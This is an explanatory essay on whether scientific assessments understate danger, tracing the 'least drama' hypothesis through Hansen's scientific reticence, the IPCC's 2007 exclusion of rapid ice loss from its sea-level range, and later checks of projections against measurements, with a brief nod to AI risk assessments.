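# "Erring on the side of least drama": do scientific assessments understate danger, in climate science and in AI?

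## What does "erring on the side of least drama" mean?

In the study of how scientists advise governments, "erring on the side of least drama" means settling on the less alarming answer when unsure how bad a danger is. The claim that scientists tend to do this is called the least-drama hypothesis. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) put the phrase forward in *Climate change prediction*, with global warming in mind. Governments plan on the strength of expert reports, so if the reports underestimate sea level rise, sea walls will be built too low. Governments now commission similar reports on the risks of artificial intelligence, and the same doubt applies to them.

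Such a report is usually called an assessment. A panel of experts reviews the published research and summarizes the state of knowledge for governments. In climate science, the main body producing these assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988 and which now has 195 member countries. The IPCC (2024) says it does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports, and they give each finding a standard term for how certain it is. Thousands more comment on the drafts. The seventh round of reports began in July 2023, but governments have yet to settle when they will come out, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

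### Hansen and "scientific reticence"

James Hansen, a climate scientist then at NASA, described a similar idea six years before the phrase appeared. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) used "scientific reticence" to mean a reluctance among scientists to state alarming conclusions plainly. He gave an example from a court case between car manufacturers and California's air regulator. He had asserted that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions went on growing. The manufacturers' lawyer got him to concede that he was not a glaciologist, then asked him to identify glaciologists who agreed with him in public: "Name one!" He could not do so on the spot, although he had found in conversation and by email that the relevant scientists were deeply worried about what unchecked warming would do to the ice sheets.

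Hansen offered several reasons for this reticence. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative, and he believed they were better at winning research money. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund Hansen's own group after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels. He also thought journals accepted papers more readily when their authors had "larded" them with caveats. Finally, he argued that scientists feel the fear of "crying wolf" right away, while any blame for "fiddling while Rome burns" comes later.

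This is thin evidence, and Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that the reticence existed. His paper also makes two separate claims, one that scientists hold back and the other about how fast ice sheets could raise sea level. Hansen supposed, as an illustration, that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every decade. Over nine decades, the additions (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 256) come to 511 cm, which gives his figure of about five metres this century. He conceded that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time. A reader can accept his accounts of Mercer and the lawyer and still think that a ten-year doubling time is far too short.

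Hansen did not want the IPCC to speak more boldly either. He thought its extreme care gave its conclusions authority, and was probably unavoidable in a document that most of the world's governments must accept. He instead proposed an extra report in plain language from the US National Academy of Sciences. His phrase "scientific reticence" was still in use eighteen years later, when Spratt (2025) asked *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*

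### The 2013 paper

Hansen saw caution as something scientific authority requires, while Brysse and colleagues saw it as a possible bias in the assessments themselves. Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes are historians of science, Jessica O'Reilly is a social scientist, and Michael Oppenheimer is a geoscientist at Princeton. They were responding to sceptics who for two decades had accused climate scientists of "alarmism", or exaggerating the threat to get press coverage and grants. Scientists had been publishing specific projections since the late 1980s, so by then the accusation could be checked.

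The four authors collected earlier checks instead of running a new one. In those checks, other researchers had compared IPCC projections of temperature, sea level and other variables with what happened afterwards. The four added short discussions of hurricanes and thawing permafrost, and drew on a study of whether words like "catastrophic" and "urgent" in the climate literature fitted the findings they described. They found a mix of accurate and low projections, with high ones rarer. Some of the checks used much the same data, as the authors acknowledge, so their result rests on fewer independent tests than the number of studies suggests.

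This kind of comparison can show that a projection was too low, but not why. To find out why, Brysse and O'Reilly held open-ended interviews between 2008 and 2011, Brysse with scientists who worked on the ozone layer and O'Reilly with scientists who studied or assessed the West Antarctic ice sheet. Two episodes emerged from the interviews. In 1992, NASA warned of an Arctic ozone hole that then failed to form. In 2007, the IPCC decided to leave possible future changes in ice-sheet dynamics (how fast an ice sheet flows into the sea, not how fast its surface melts) out of its sea-level range.

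Unlike Hansen, Brysse and colleagues try to explain why scientists' errors would fall mostly on one side. Hansen had written of scientists who stay in a comfort zone where they need not worry about being slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues reply that a general fear of error would make scientists cautious in both directions, since a projection that is too low is as wrong as one that is too high. Likewise, staying close to colleagues' views should leave some estimates above the truth and some below. If the errors fall mostly on one side, they argue, scientists must fear over-prediction more than under-prediction. They propose that because scientists prize restraint, objectivity and dispassion, they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one.

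I don't think the inference is conclusive, because errors can fall mostly on one side for a more mundane reason.

If the first estimate of a quantity is low and the evidence keeps moving upwards, experts who revise slowly will underestimate it every time, even if they have no fear of drama. Brysse and colleagues partly concede this when they note that predictions may lag behind a climate system that responds nonlinearly. Their best counterargument comes from a non-political dispute. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed off the dinosaurs when they first heard it, and the palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote in 1982 that his colleagues preferred whichever hypothesis caused "minimum astonishment". This suggests that scientists demand more evidence for more dramatic claims, but the meteorite hypothesis was also new, and scientists ask more of any new idea.

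### False alarms and misses

Brysse and colleagues connect their thesis to the statistical distinction between a Type 1 error, accepting an effect that is not real, and a Type 2 error, missing one that is. A smoke detector makes a Type 1 error when it goes off over burnt toast and a Type 2 error when it stays silent in a fire. With a given sensor, the manufacturer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

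Which error to tolerate depends on how much harm each does. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and always works, while a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Running is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100 divided by 10,000, or 1 per cent. An animal that runs at exactly that chance is right to do so, even though there will be no lion 99 times in 100.

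By custom, researchers limit false alarms by calling a result significant only if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5 per cent of the time. They set no equally strict limit on misses, known as Type 2 errors. Brysse and colleagues cite a statistics text whose author considers a Type 2 error hardly an error, only a missed opportunity. Brysse and colleagues think this caution about false alarms is mostly healthy because it protects science from fads, but harmful when people are waiting for the result to decide whether to protect themselves.

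The lion example does not fully carry over to scientific assessments. Nesse's calculation is about when an animal should run, which it can do without believing there is a lion. Similarly, a panel could report a 1 per cent chance of disaster and leave governments to decide whether to act, and it would then have made neither error. The two errors arise when the panel has to decide yes or no, either on whether to accept a claim or on whether to include a process in the projection. For such decisions, Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the evidence we should require depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a claim that a drug is free of poison needs more support than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

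### Three ways to understate a danger

To understate a danger is to give it less weight than the available evidence supports, and to overstate it is to give it more. A forecast can turn out wrong without doing either. If the evidence at the time pointed to a small rise in sea level and the sea then rose a lot, the forecasters were mistaken but did not understate the danger. This matters for the 2013 paper because comparing forecasts with outcomes picks out all the low ones, whether they understated the evidence or followed it.

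The plainest way to understate is to publish a best estimate that is too low. A best estimate is the single value that a panel treats as most likely, or the middle of its range. For example, a panel might publish 40 cm when the evidence supports 60. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were more severe than the ones in the report. If so, the report understated in the full sense, though this is one man's testimony about what others thought.

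A panel can also get the best estimate right but leave out the tail, the unlikely and extreme end of the range of outcomes. In Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a 2019 article, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and the philosopher Dale Jamieson show how this can happen without anyone being timid. Suppose most of the experts think that a number lies between 1 and 10, and a few think that it could be as high as 100. The panel reports 1 to 10 because that is the range everyone accepts. The omission results from the consensus process, in which a panel agrees on wording that all or nearly all its members can accept.

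If the answer 5 has a probability of 90 per cent and the answer 100 has a probability of 10 per cent, the most likely value is 5, but the average is 14.5, which is above the top of the published range. Trimming understates the danger when the long tail is on the dangerous side, as it is for ice sheets. If the dissenters had instead thought that the answer might be close to zero, the same procedure would have cut off the reassuring end.

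The third way is to leave the numbers alone and soften the words. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "likely" covers any probability from 66 to 100 per cent, so authors who put a finding at 97 per cent and call it "likely" are accurate but tell readers less than they know. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 of these graded terms in the IPCC's 2013 volume on physical science. The average level of confidence was "medium", and the strongest terms never made up more than 8 per cent in the summaries or the main text. They call the tone "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are warming the planet. The contrast proves less than they suggest, because scientists can be sure about the warming and still be unsure about rainfall in one region.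 A count of terms cannot separate real doubt from overly cautious wording. That would require comparing the term used for each finding with the evidence behind it.

### How far the authors themselves go

Brysse and colleagues present their idea as a hypothesis that needs more research. They acknowledge that they examined only a small share of the projections climate scientists have made, but defend the choice by saying that these are the ones the public argues about. They accept that each low projection may have several causes. On West Antarctica, they write that "only time will tell" whether the cautious choice of 2007 leads to under-prediction. They do not mean the hypothesis as a criticism of scientists, whose restraint, they think, has mostly served people well.

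Later retellings are less guarded than the original. In *Why Scientists Got the Fast Pace of Arctic Warming Wrong*, a 2022 Scientific American column, Oreskes writes that she and her colleagues had "pointed out" a bias, and that scientists chose lower projections because they did not want critics to accuse them of exaggerating. The four had given a somewhat different explanation in 2013. They argued then that outside attacks could not fully explain the pattern, since it turned up in many countries and had begun before some of the best-known attacks. They attributed it mainly to values that scientists hold regardless of such attacks.

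The 2019 article keeps closer to the evidence. By then the researchers had studied assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and West Antarctica, and they report the same tendency in all three. They also report little reason to doubt the results of assessments overall, and say that determining whether these pressures were at work in a particular case requires a close look at how the panel reached its figure.

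## How did rapid ice loss come to be left out of the 2007 sea-level range?

If the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres. Brysse and colleagues put the time this would take at a few centuries to a few millennia. The fast end of that range matters far more than the slow end to someone planning a sea wall, because five metres spread evenly over 500 years is a metre per century. In 2007 the IPCC published a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea level rise by the end of this century, which left out any future speeding up of the ice.

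### Ice that moved faster than the models

West Antarctica is vulnerable because its ice rests on rock well below sea level. The glaciers there drain into floating ice shelves, which catch on islands and underwater rocks and so hold back the ice behind them. Melting a shelf barely changes the sea level because the shelf is already floating, but once it is gone, the ice behind it flows into the sea faster. Mercer warned of this in 1978.

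Between 31 January and 5 March 2002, scientists saw a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula fall apart, and the glaciers behind it sped up. *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in *Science* by Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, uses the collapse as its main example of what ice-sheet models missed. The models reproduced neither the sudden break-up nor the way the shelf had held back the glaciers. Hansen explained that researchers had designed the models to match ancient changes, which took thousands of years.

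The models even got the direction of recent change in the ice sheets wrong. On the blog RealClimate (2007), the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf compared model results for 1993 to 2003 with measurements. In the models, the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets gained enough ice to lower the sea by 0.1 mm a year, but measurements showed them losing enough to raise it by about 0.4 mm a year. By early 2007, Hansen could also cite satellite measurements of changes in gravity, which showed each ice sheet losing about 150 cubic kilometres of ice a year, at least twice the rate of several years before.

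Some of the evidence was less worrying. Measurements for Antarctica alone were too uncertain to show whether it was lowering sea level slightly or raising it by up to 0.55 mm a year. Most of West Antarctica's ice leaves through two large shelves, the Ross and the Ronne-Filchner, and according to chapter 10 of the 2007 report (IPCC 2007), the ice feeding them was thickening or near balance. Some experts thought the fast changes elsewhere were fluctuations lasting a decade or so, which would matter little to anyone planning for centuries.

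The IPCC had been more confident in its previous report, in 2001. It judged that West Antarctica would stay stable until 2100, and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast the ice sheet could lose ice after that. By 2007 scientists had learned more about the ice sheet. Its stability until 2100 looked doubtful and the IPCC no longer trusted the models behind the upper limit, so it published no projection for West Antarctica before or after 2100.

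### Four options

Brysse and colleagues describe four things that the authors of the 2007 report could have done:

- run the existing ice-sheet models anyway, with a warning about their faults;
- make rough estimates by several simple methods, print all the results and discuss how far to trust each one;
- calculate the processes they understood and label the answer a probable lower bound;
- calculate the processes they understood and assume that the ice would go on flowing at its recent speed.

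They took the last option. They rejected the rough estimates partly because the research was only just emerging and had not yet passed peer review. They also considered calling their range a lower bound. One objection to that label is that ice flow might slow, making the true figure lower.

The published range covers six scenarios for future emissions. Rahmstorf broke down the projection for the highest one, which sets the top of the range. Seawater expands as it warms, and this adds 28 cm by about 2095. Mountain glaciers add 12 cm. At the surface of the two ice sheets, the models projected that extra snowfall would outweigh extra melting, which subtracts 3 cm. Ice flow, assumed to continue at its 1993 to 2003 rate, adds 3 cm. The total is 40 cm, with no net contribution from Greenland and Antarctica.

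If the ice had returned to its older, slower pace, the projection would have dropped by only about 3 cm. If the flow had sped up in step with global temperature, the top of the range would have risen by 10 to 20 cm, according to the 2007 assessment's own illustration. Labelling the range a "probable lower bound" therefore risked a much smaller error than leaving the label off.

The IPCC did warn readers that its range left out rapid ice loss. The heading over the sea-level figures in the IPCC (2007) summary is "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Below the table, the summary explains that the models left out the full effects of changing ice flow "because a basis in published literature is lacking". It gives the illustration of 10 to 20 cm, but says that larger values could not be excluded and that too little was understood to offer a best estimate or an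 upper bound. A careful reader could add the illustration to the table's maximum of 59 cm and get 69 to 79 cm, but the table does not include those higher figures.

Some newspapers reported that the IPCC had cut its worst case from 88 cm to 59 cm, and others reported a cut to 43 cm. These comparisons were false because the 88 cm in the 2001 report included an allowance for uncertainty about ice on land. Without it, the top of the 2001 range was 70 cm. Rahmstorf then adjusted for the different end date, which lowered the figure to 65 cm, and for the different way of stating the uncertainty, which lowered it to 62 cm. On a like-for-like basis, the top of the range had gone from 62 cm to 59 cm.

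Even the 88 cm in the 2001 range made almost no provision for rapid ice loss, the danger that worried people in 2007. Its allowance for changing ice flow was 10 per cent of the computed loss from Greenland and nothing for Antarctica, because the 2001 authors thought a West Antarctic break-up this century very unlikely. The 2007 report therefore had no earlier estimate of rapid Antarctic loss to remove, but the evidence had changed since 2001, making the gap harder to justify.

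The sea-level column also left out the extra carbon dioxide that stays in the air because warmer land and sea absorb less of it. The table's temperature column included this effect and ran up to 6.4°C, while the sea-level figures covered warming only up to about 5.2°C. Rahmstorf guessed that correcting the mismatch would add about 15 cm. With 20 cm for ice flow, the top of the range would be 94 cm, and he thought that nobody could rule out more than a metre.

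### How the panel agrees on a text

The IPCC's working method helps explain the choice. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. According to a guide from Climate Access, the leaders of each working group then choose authors from these nominees and from other scientists whose publications they know. Working Group I covers the physical science, and Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and adaptation to them.

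*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recommends the IPCC's procedure as a model for AI researchers and describes it as agreement by argument over repeated meetings. The IPCC's authors do not vote, and where they cannot agree, they may use standard terms for uncertainty or describe rival interpretations side by side. The procedure does not require them to leave out a disputed quantity.

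The need for agreement does make it easy to leave out rapid ice loss. Suppose a third of the authors think faster ice flow will add 10 cm by 2100, a third think 50 cm, and the rest think nobody can tell. No single number will satisfy all three groups, but they can all accept a sentence saying that understanding is limited. The table still needs an assumption about ice flow, and the least contentious one is that the ice will keep moving at the speed already measured.

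The IPCC's reliance on published research had a similar effect. A panel that reviews published research has trouble with a question when the literature on it is only a year or two old. Two of the papers that estimated ice loss without a full model missed the deadline for the report, although the report's authors had seen some of the methods and results. The rule did have exceptions, and the procedures then in force (IPCC 2003) included an annex on how to use unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources.

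The IPCC also applied the rule unevenly to the two possible assumptions. It left out faster flow for lack of a published basis, but it had no better basis for assuming constant flow. The published measurement covered only 1993 to 2003, and the IPCC itself chose to extend it for a century. Rahmstorf saw no scientific basis for doing so, since the IPCC had reported that the loss came from a recent acceleration. He added that he would not have got away with such an error calculation in a first-semester physics assignment.

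### What governments changed

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2018), a draft report goes through three reviews. Experts comment first, then governments and experts together, and finally governments comment on the Summary for Policymakers. Governments then "accept" the chapters, which the procedures define to mean that they have not discussed them line by line. They do go through the summary line by line, with the authors in the room, and must agree to every sentence.

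The governments' review looks like the obvious place for a warning about ice to have been removed. The draft they received has survived, so anyone can check. *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006) is dated 27 October 2006, and the governments met in Paris from 29 January to 1 February 2007. The table compares the draft with the approved version for the highest-emissions scenario.

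| | Draft, October 2006 | Approved summary, February 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected rise | 0.28 to 0.58 m, central estimate 0.43 m | 0.26 to 0.59 m, no central estimate |
| Compared with the 2001 report | Projections "smaller" | Midpoints within 10 per cent of the 2001 averages |
| Extra rise if ice flow speeds up with temperature | 10 to 25 per cent of the central estimate (4 to 11 cm) | 10 to 20 cm at the top of the range |
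| Beyond that | Too little understanding to judge how likely it is | Same, plus: larger values not excluded, and no upper bound possible |

The approved text is more alarming about ice than the draft. It roughly doubled the illustration of faster flow, dropped the claim that projections had shrunk, and added an admission that there was no upper bound. Comparing the two versions does not show who asked for each change, because the authors could revise the draft in response to governments' comments before the Paris meeting. But the scientists had left faster ice flow out of the range before the governments met, so diplomats at the meeting did not cause the omission.

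Approval also blocked some warnings. The German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, wanted to add to the summary that the models gave a rise of 1.2 mm a year for 1961 to 2003, when the measured rise was 1.8 mm. The summary omitted this, though the full report contains the information. The Germans also proposed removing the assumption of constant ice flow from the table, so that the table would contain only what the models could calculate and the text would deal with the ice. Nobody supported this, and one reason the authors gave was that they could not work out the new numbers quickly enough.

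The German proposal matters for the least-drama hypothesis because it would have lowered the published figures slightly. Brysse and colleagues write that the authors chose an option "inherently less alarming than the available alternatives". That is true compared with the rough estimates, some of which ran to a metre or more, but not compared with the German proposal, which also made it clearer what the table left out. How alarming a summary is depends on what people infer from the table as well as on the size of the figures.

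### The people in the room

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed the scientists and compared the IPCC's documents. They concluded that the estimates for West Antarctica had disappeared partly because of new information and partly because of how the IPCC selected authors and organised their work. *Assessing Assessments* (O'Reilly, 2009), an earlier summary of the research, lists four factors: the make-up of the writing teams, the reshuffling of chapters between reports, the methods for calculating uncertainty, and the new data.

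The assessment's authors agreed that the new data came first. None of them mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to the long passages of the 2012 study that Curry (2012) reproduces in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. That is evidence against the idea that cautious colleagues silenced worried ones. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the group settled on the one thing nobody disputed without feeling any pressure.

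Other teams working under the same rules handled similar uncertainty differently. Working Group II gave a range of outcomes for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated how confident it was. For climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles, the 2007 report gave the whole spread of plausible values with their probabilities. The rules therefore allowed the physical-science team to publish a wide range for ice, but it decided not to.

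O'Reilly and her co-authors suggest that the IPCC authors were perhaps right not to force a consensus where none existed, but could have printed the range of possible numbers and said openly that they disagreed. They also note that IPCC authors write each report knowing that another will follow. A gap is easier to accept if colleagues can fill it in six years, as the IPCC's later reports did, but a town already designing its sea wall could not wait that long.

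### The defence and the critics

In interviews, Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, who had all helped to draft the summary, defended the decision as the best judgement possible with what they knew. Some of their colleagues called it brave. Oppenheimer and colleagues had argued in *Science* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus fixed policymakers' attention on expected outcomes, when they also needed to know about extreme ones. In January 2008, five of the scientists who had worked on the summary, including Solomon and Alley, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They called the criticism misleading and denied that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk.

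The IPCC had a good case for leaving rapid ice loss out. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, sums up the defence by pointing out that the summary said there was no consensus on the size of the effect. The table's heading also stated the exclusion. If the IPCC had published a number for a process that nobody could model, governments might have relied on it more than it deserved.

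Some scientists still argue this way. Lipscomb (2025) and his co-authors argue that planners should not act on results like those of an influential study that projected rapid sea level rise from Antarctica until a diverse group of experts judges the evidence strong enough. They fear that towns will adapt to the wrong thing and then face "whiplash" when the science changes. In a reply to a reviewer, they object to including any process too poorly understood for a robust projection, saying this wastes scarce money and damages the credibility of climate science.

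Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered for the critics that people remember numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications in the text. By then, the 59 cm figure was often used in public debate without any qualification. In an interview with Peck (2007), a reporter for *IEEE Spectrum*, Oppenheimer had said that Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known sceptic about the urgency of climate policy, was touring the United States citing the IPCC's range as proof that sea level rise was no big deal.

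The critics also argued that other methods were available. In the passages of their article that the environmental magazine Grist reprinted, Oppenheimer and his co-authors name two. Scientists could project this century's sea-level rise from the past relation between temperature and sea level. For the longer term, they could use structured expert judgement, which means asking experts separately for probabilities under fixed rules and combining the answers. The article also cites ozone research as a precedent. Until 1985, nearly all models of the ozone layer left out certain chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted. Then scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, and those reactions turned out to be the cause.

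Not all the critics wanted a more alarming report. Judith Curry, the climate scientist who reproduced the passages from the 2012 study, thinks the IPCC claims more agreement than exists. She found no "shenanigans" in the case and blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report. But she too wanted the IPCC to publish the full range of plausible scenarios, including back-of-the-envelope ones, because leaving out West Antarctica did not help policymakers.

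But much of the case against the decision comes from the same few people. Oppenheimer led the 2007 criticism, then co-wrote with O'Reilly and Oreskes both the 2012 study of the decision and the 2013 paper that offers it as an example of erring on the side of least drama. Their account of what happened is well documented, and the IPCC's own texts support it. Their interpretation of the motive deserves more caution, because Oppenheimer had criticized the decision before the research appeared.

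Later findings are also weak evidence against the authors, because nobody in 2006 could have read them. RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments that concluded the sea might rise by more than a metre by 2100, including one for the Dutch government's Delta Commission. Some individual estimates went up to two metres. Holding these findings against the authors would be close to outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what people knew when they made it.

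The authors were justified in giving no best estimate for faster ice flow, because they had none. The table is harder to defend. They had measured a recent acceleration, calculated an illustrative figure of 10 to 20 cm, and believed that larger values were possible, yet they gave none of this any weight in the range. The summary as a whole was accurate about the ice, but the table, which is the part people quoted, understated the danger. This doesn't settle whether the reason was a fear of drama or a preference for what the models could calculate.

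### A worked example

An invented example shows why an omission of this kind is easy to overlook. A panel can quantify several causes of sea level rise, which together give a median rise of 0.40 m by 2100 and a 5 to 95 per cent range of 0.25 to 0.55 m, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The panel leaves out one more process, which has a 15 per cent chance of adding 0.5 m, whatever the other causes do, and otherwise adds nothing.

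If rapid ice loss is put back into the estimate, the rise still follows the original curve, around 0.40 m, in 85 of 100 imagined futures. In the other 15, the whole curve moves up by half a metre and centres on 0.90 m.

The median is the value with 50 of the 100 futures below it. Nearly all the 15 bad futures lie well above the middle, so the lower 50 must come from the 85 ordinary ones. Fifty out of 85 is 59 per cent, and the 59th percentile of the original curve is 0.42 m. The best estimate has risen by only 2 cm, which hardly anyone would notice.

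The 95th percentile is the value with only five futures above it. Almost all the ordinary futures lie below 0.75 m, so the top five all come from the 15 bad ones. Five is a third of 15, so the 95th percentile is the point on the shifted curve with two-thirds of the bad futures below it, which is 0.94 m.

| | Process left out | Process included |
|---|---|---|
| Median rise | 0.40 m | 0.42 m |
| 95th percentile | 0.55 m | 0.94 m |
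| Chance of more than 0.55 m | 5 per cent | 19 per cent |

A town that builds its wall for a rise of 0.55 m believes there is a 1 in 20 chance that the sea will rise higher, when the real chance is almost 1 in 5. Someone who checked only the panel's best estimate would miss this error, because that estimate is nearly perfect.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 15 per cent chance of faster ice flow. If the chance were only 4 per cent, the 95th percentile would be about 0.61 m, because futures with faster flow would not fill the top 5 per cent. The strongest argument for leaving the process out is that the IPCC said in 2007 that it could not assess this likelihood. But a panel unsure whether the chance was 4 or 15 per cent could publish both results, 0.61 m and 0.94 m, and both are higher than the 0.55 m it publishes by leaving the process out.

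## Did climate projections turn out too low?

Some did. Sea level rose faster than the IPCC projected in its 2001 and 2007 reports, and Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than projected. Temperature has mostly followed the projections. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming and too much sea level rise, while the sea level projections in its 2013 report have so far been close to right. These comparisons don't explain why the projections were wrong.

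### The evidence available in 2013

*Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) is the first comparison that Brysse and colleagues used. Hansen was one of its seven authors. It compares observations with the projections in the IPCC's 2001 report, which start in 1990. The IPCC's best estimate was that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year from 1993 to 2006.

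Published percentages for this gap vary widely. Brysse and colleagues put the observed rise at more than 50 per cent above the projection, while the Copenhagen Diagnosis, a 2009 review they cite, puts it at about 80 per cent above. Skeptical Science, summarizing a 2012 paper by Rahmstorf and two co-authors, gives about 60 per cent for the 2001 and 2007 reports together. The percentages differ mostly because they are calculated from slightly different rates. A measured 3.2 mm a year is 60 per cent more than a projected 2.0, and a measured 3.4 is 79 per cent more than a projected 1.9. In absolute terms, the sea was rising 1 to 1.5 mm a year faster than the IPCC's central figure.

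In the 2007 paper, measured sea level ran along the top edge of the IPCC's widest range, which allowed for uncertainty about ice on land. The best estimate was therefore too low, but the published range did reach the outcome. The largest contributions to the fast rise came from warming seawater and from glaciers outside the polar regions. The ice sheets had added little by then, although their share was growing quickly, so they can explain only part of the early shortfall in the projections. Rahmstorf and colleagues also warned that the projections and measurements overlapped for only a short period, and that natural swings lasting a decade could account for much of the discrepancy.

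Estimates of the measured rate of sea-level rise have since come down a little. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the IPCC's main measurements, puts the rise at 108.9 mm from 1993 to 2025 and 69.7 mm from 2006 to 2025. The difference is 39.2 mm over the 13 years to 2006, or 3.0 mm a year. The same subtraction using the IPCC's 2021 figures gives 2.8 mm a year. One likely reason for the lower estimates is that researchers have corrected for drift in the instruments on the early satellites. The projection of under 2 mm a year still looks low against 3.0, but by a smaller margin than before.

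In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. checked the older reports' forecasts against measurements. According to Brysse and colleagues, he could test the sea level forecasts of three reports, and found that the sea had risen faster than forecast in 1996 and 2001 but more slowly than the middle forecast of 1990. The 1990 temperature forecast was also too high, while those of the next three reports, taken together, agreed with the measurements. Brysse and colleagues conclude that the three most recent assessments show either no bias or underestimation. That is true, but it leaves out the 1990 report, the only one whose forecasts were too high.

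The other two pieces of evidence are reviews. In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council wrote that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative" on several countries' carbon dioxide emissions, on surface temperature and on sea level. Emissions are an odd item to judge for accuracy because, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge, the IPCC's emission scenarios are what-if assumptions fed into climate models and were not meant as short-term forecasts. The committee's suspicion about temperature seems at odds with Pielke's finding that forecasts after 1990 had done well.

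The Copenhagen Diagnosis, by an international group of climate scientists, describes the most striking case. In 2007 the summer minimum of Arctic sea ice fell far below the previous record and below the worst case in the models the IPCC assessed that year. The following summers had more ice, though still at or below the long-term downward trend, and 2012 set another record low. The models clearly underestimated the loss, but the comparison was made during a period of record lows, and no summer from 2013 to 2025 broke the 2012 record.

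The review also reports that the upper ocean took up 50 per cent more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations had shown. This helps explain why seawater expanded more than expected, but it corrects an estimate of past heat uptake rather than testing a projection. The review found that rain in already rainy regions had grown heavier faster than predicted, while warming of 0.19°C a decade over 25 years matched the models.

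Brysse and colleagues treated this review as an independent check on the 2007 paper, but Rahmstorf and Richard Somerville were authors of both.

Two other topics in the 2013 paper cannot yet be checked against outcomes. The IPCC judged in 2007 that a trend towards more intense hurricanes would "likely" continue. Three years later, a panel of ten experts with varied opinions concluded that a substantial increase in the strongest storms was only more likely than not, so the IPCC's judgment was, if anything, the bolder one. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that permafrost, or frozen ground, releases as it thaws. Permafrost holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, so the omission could only make the projected warming too small.

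### Thirty years of the 1996 projection

By 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf of Tulane University had run a much longer test, published in *Earth's Future*. They compared the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 1996 report with three decades of satellite data. The IPCC had given almost 8 cm as the most likely rise over 30 years, and the sea rose 9 cm. In Tulane's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, Törnqvist said they were "quite amazed" at how good the early projections were, given how crude the models had been.

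"Spot on" describes the IPCC's projection of total sea-level rise better than its projections of the separate contributions, whose errors partly cancelled. The figure for the ice sheets was more than 2 cm too low, but the total was only about 1 cm too low, so the figures for everything else, mainly expanding seawater and mountain glaciers, must have been about 1 cm too high combined.

The ice-sheet error probably came from limited knowledge, not from scientists understating what they knew. In the mid-1990s they knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilize parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and Greenland's ice has flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw.

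The two errors may not keep cancelling, because they need not grow at the same pace. The ice-sheet part has been speeding up, with losses quadrupling since the 1990s, according to *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025). Suppose, as an invented example, that the ice-sheet error grows with the square of time because the projection missed an acceleration, while the opposite error grows at a constant rate. After 30 years the first is 2 cm and the second 1 cm, so the projection is only 1 cm too low, and a planner would think it excellent. After 90 years the errors are 18 cm and 3 cm, so the projection is 15 cm too low.

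The verdict also depends on the length of the record. Pielke compared the same 1996 report with roughly a decade of data and judged its projections too low. After 30 years they are still too low, but only by about a tenth.

### The 2013 report

The IPCC's 2013 report was the first to include changes in ice flow for both ice sheets in its sea-level range, and its projections have been more accurate than those of earlier reports. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations* (Wang, Church and colleagues, 2021) compared the report's projections with measurements for 2007 to 2018, after removing the effect of El Niño and a slower Pacific cycle, which push sea level up and down for years at a time. The projected rise was 3.8 to 3.9 mm a year, depending on the emission scenario. The satellite record showed a rise of 3.8 to 4.0 mm a year, depending on how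 the researchers had corrected it.

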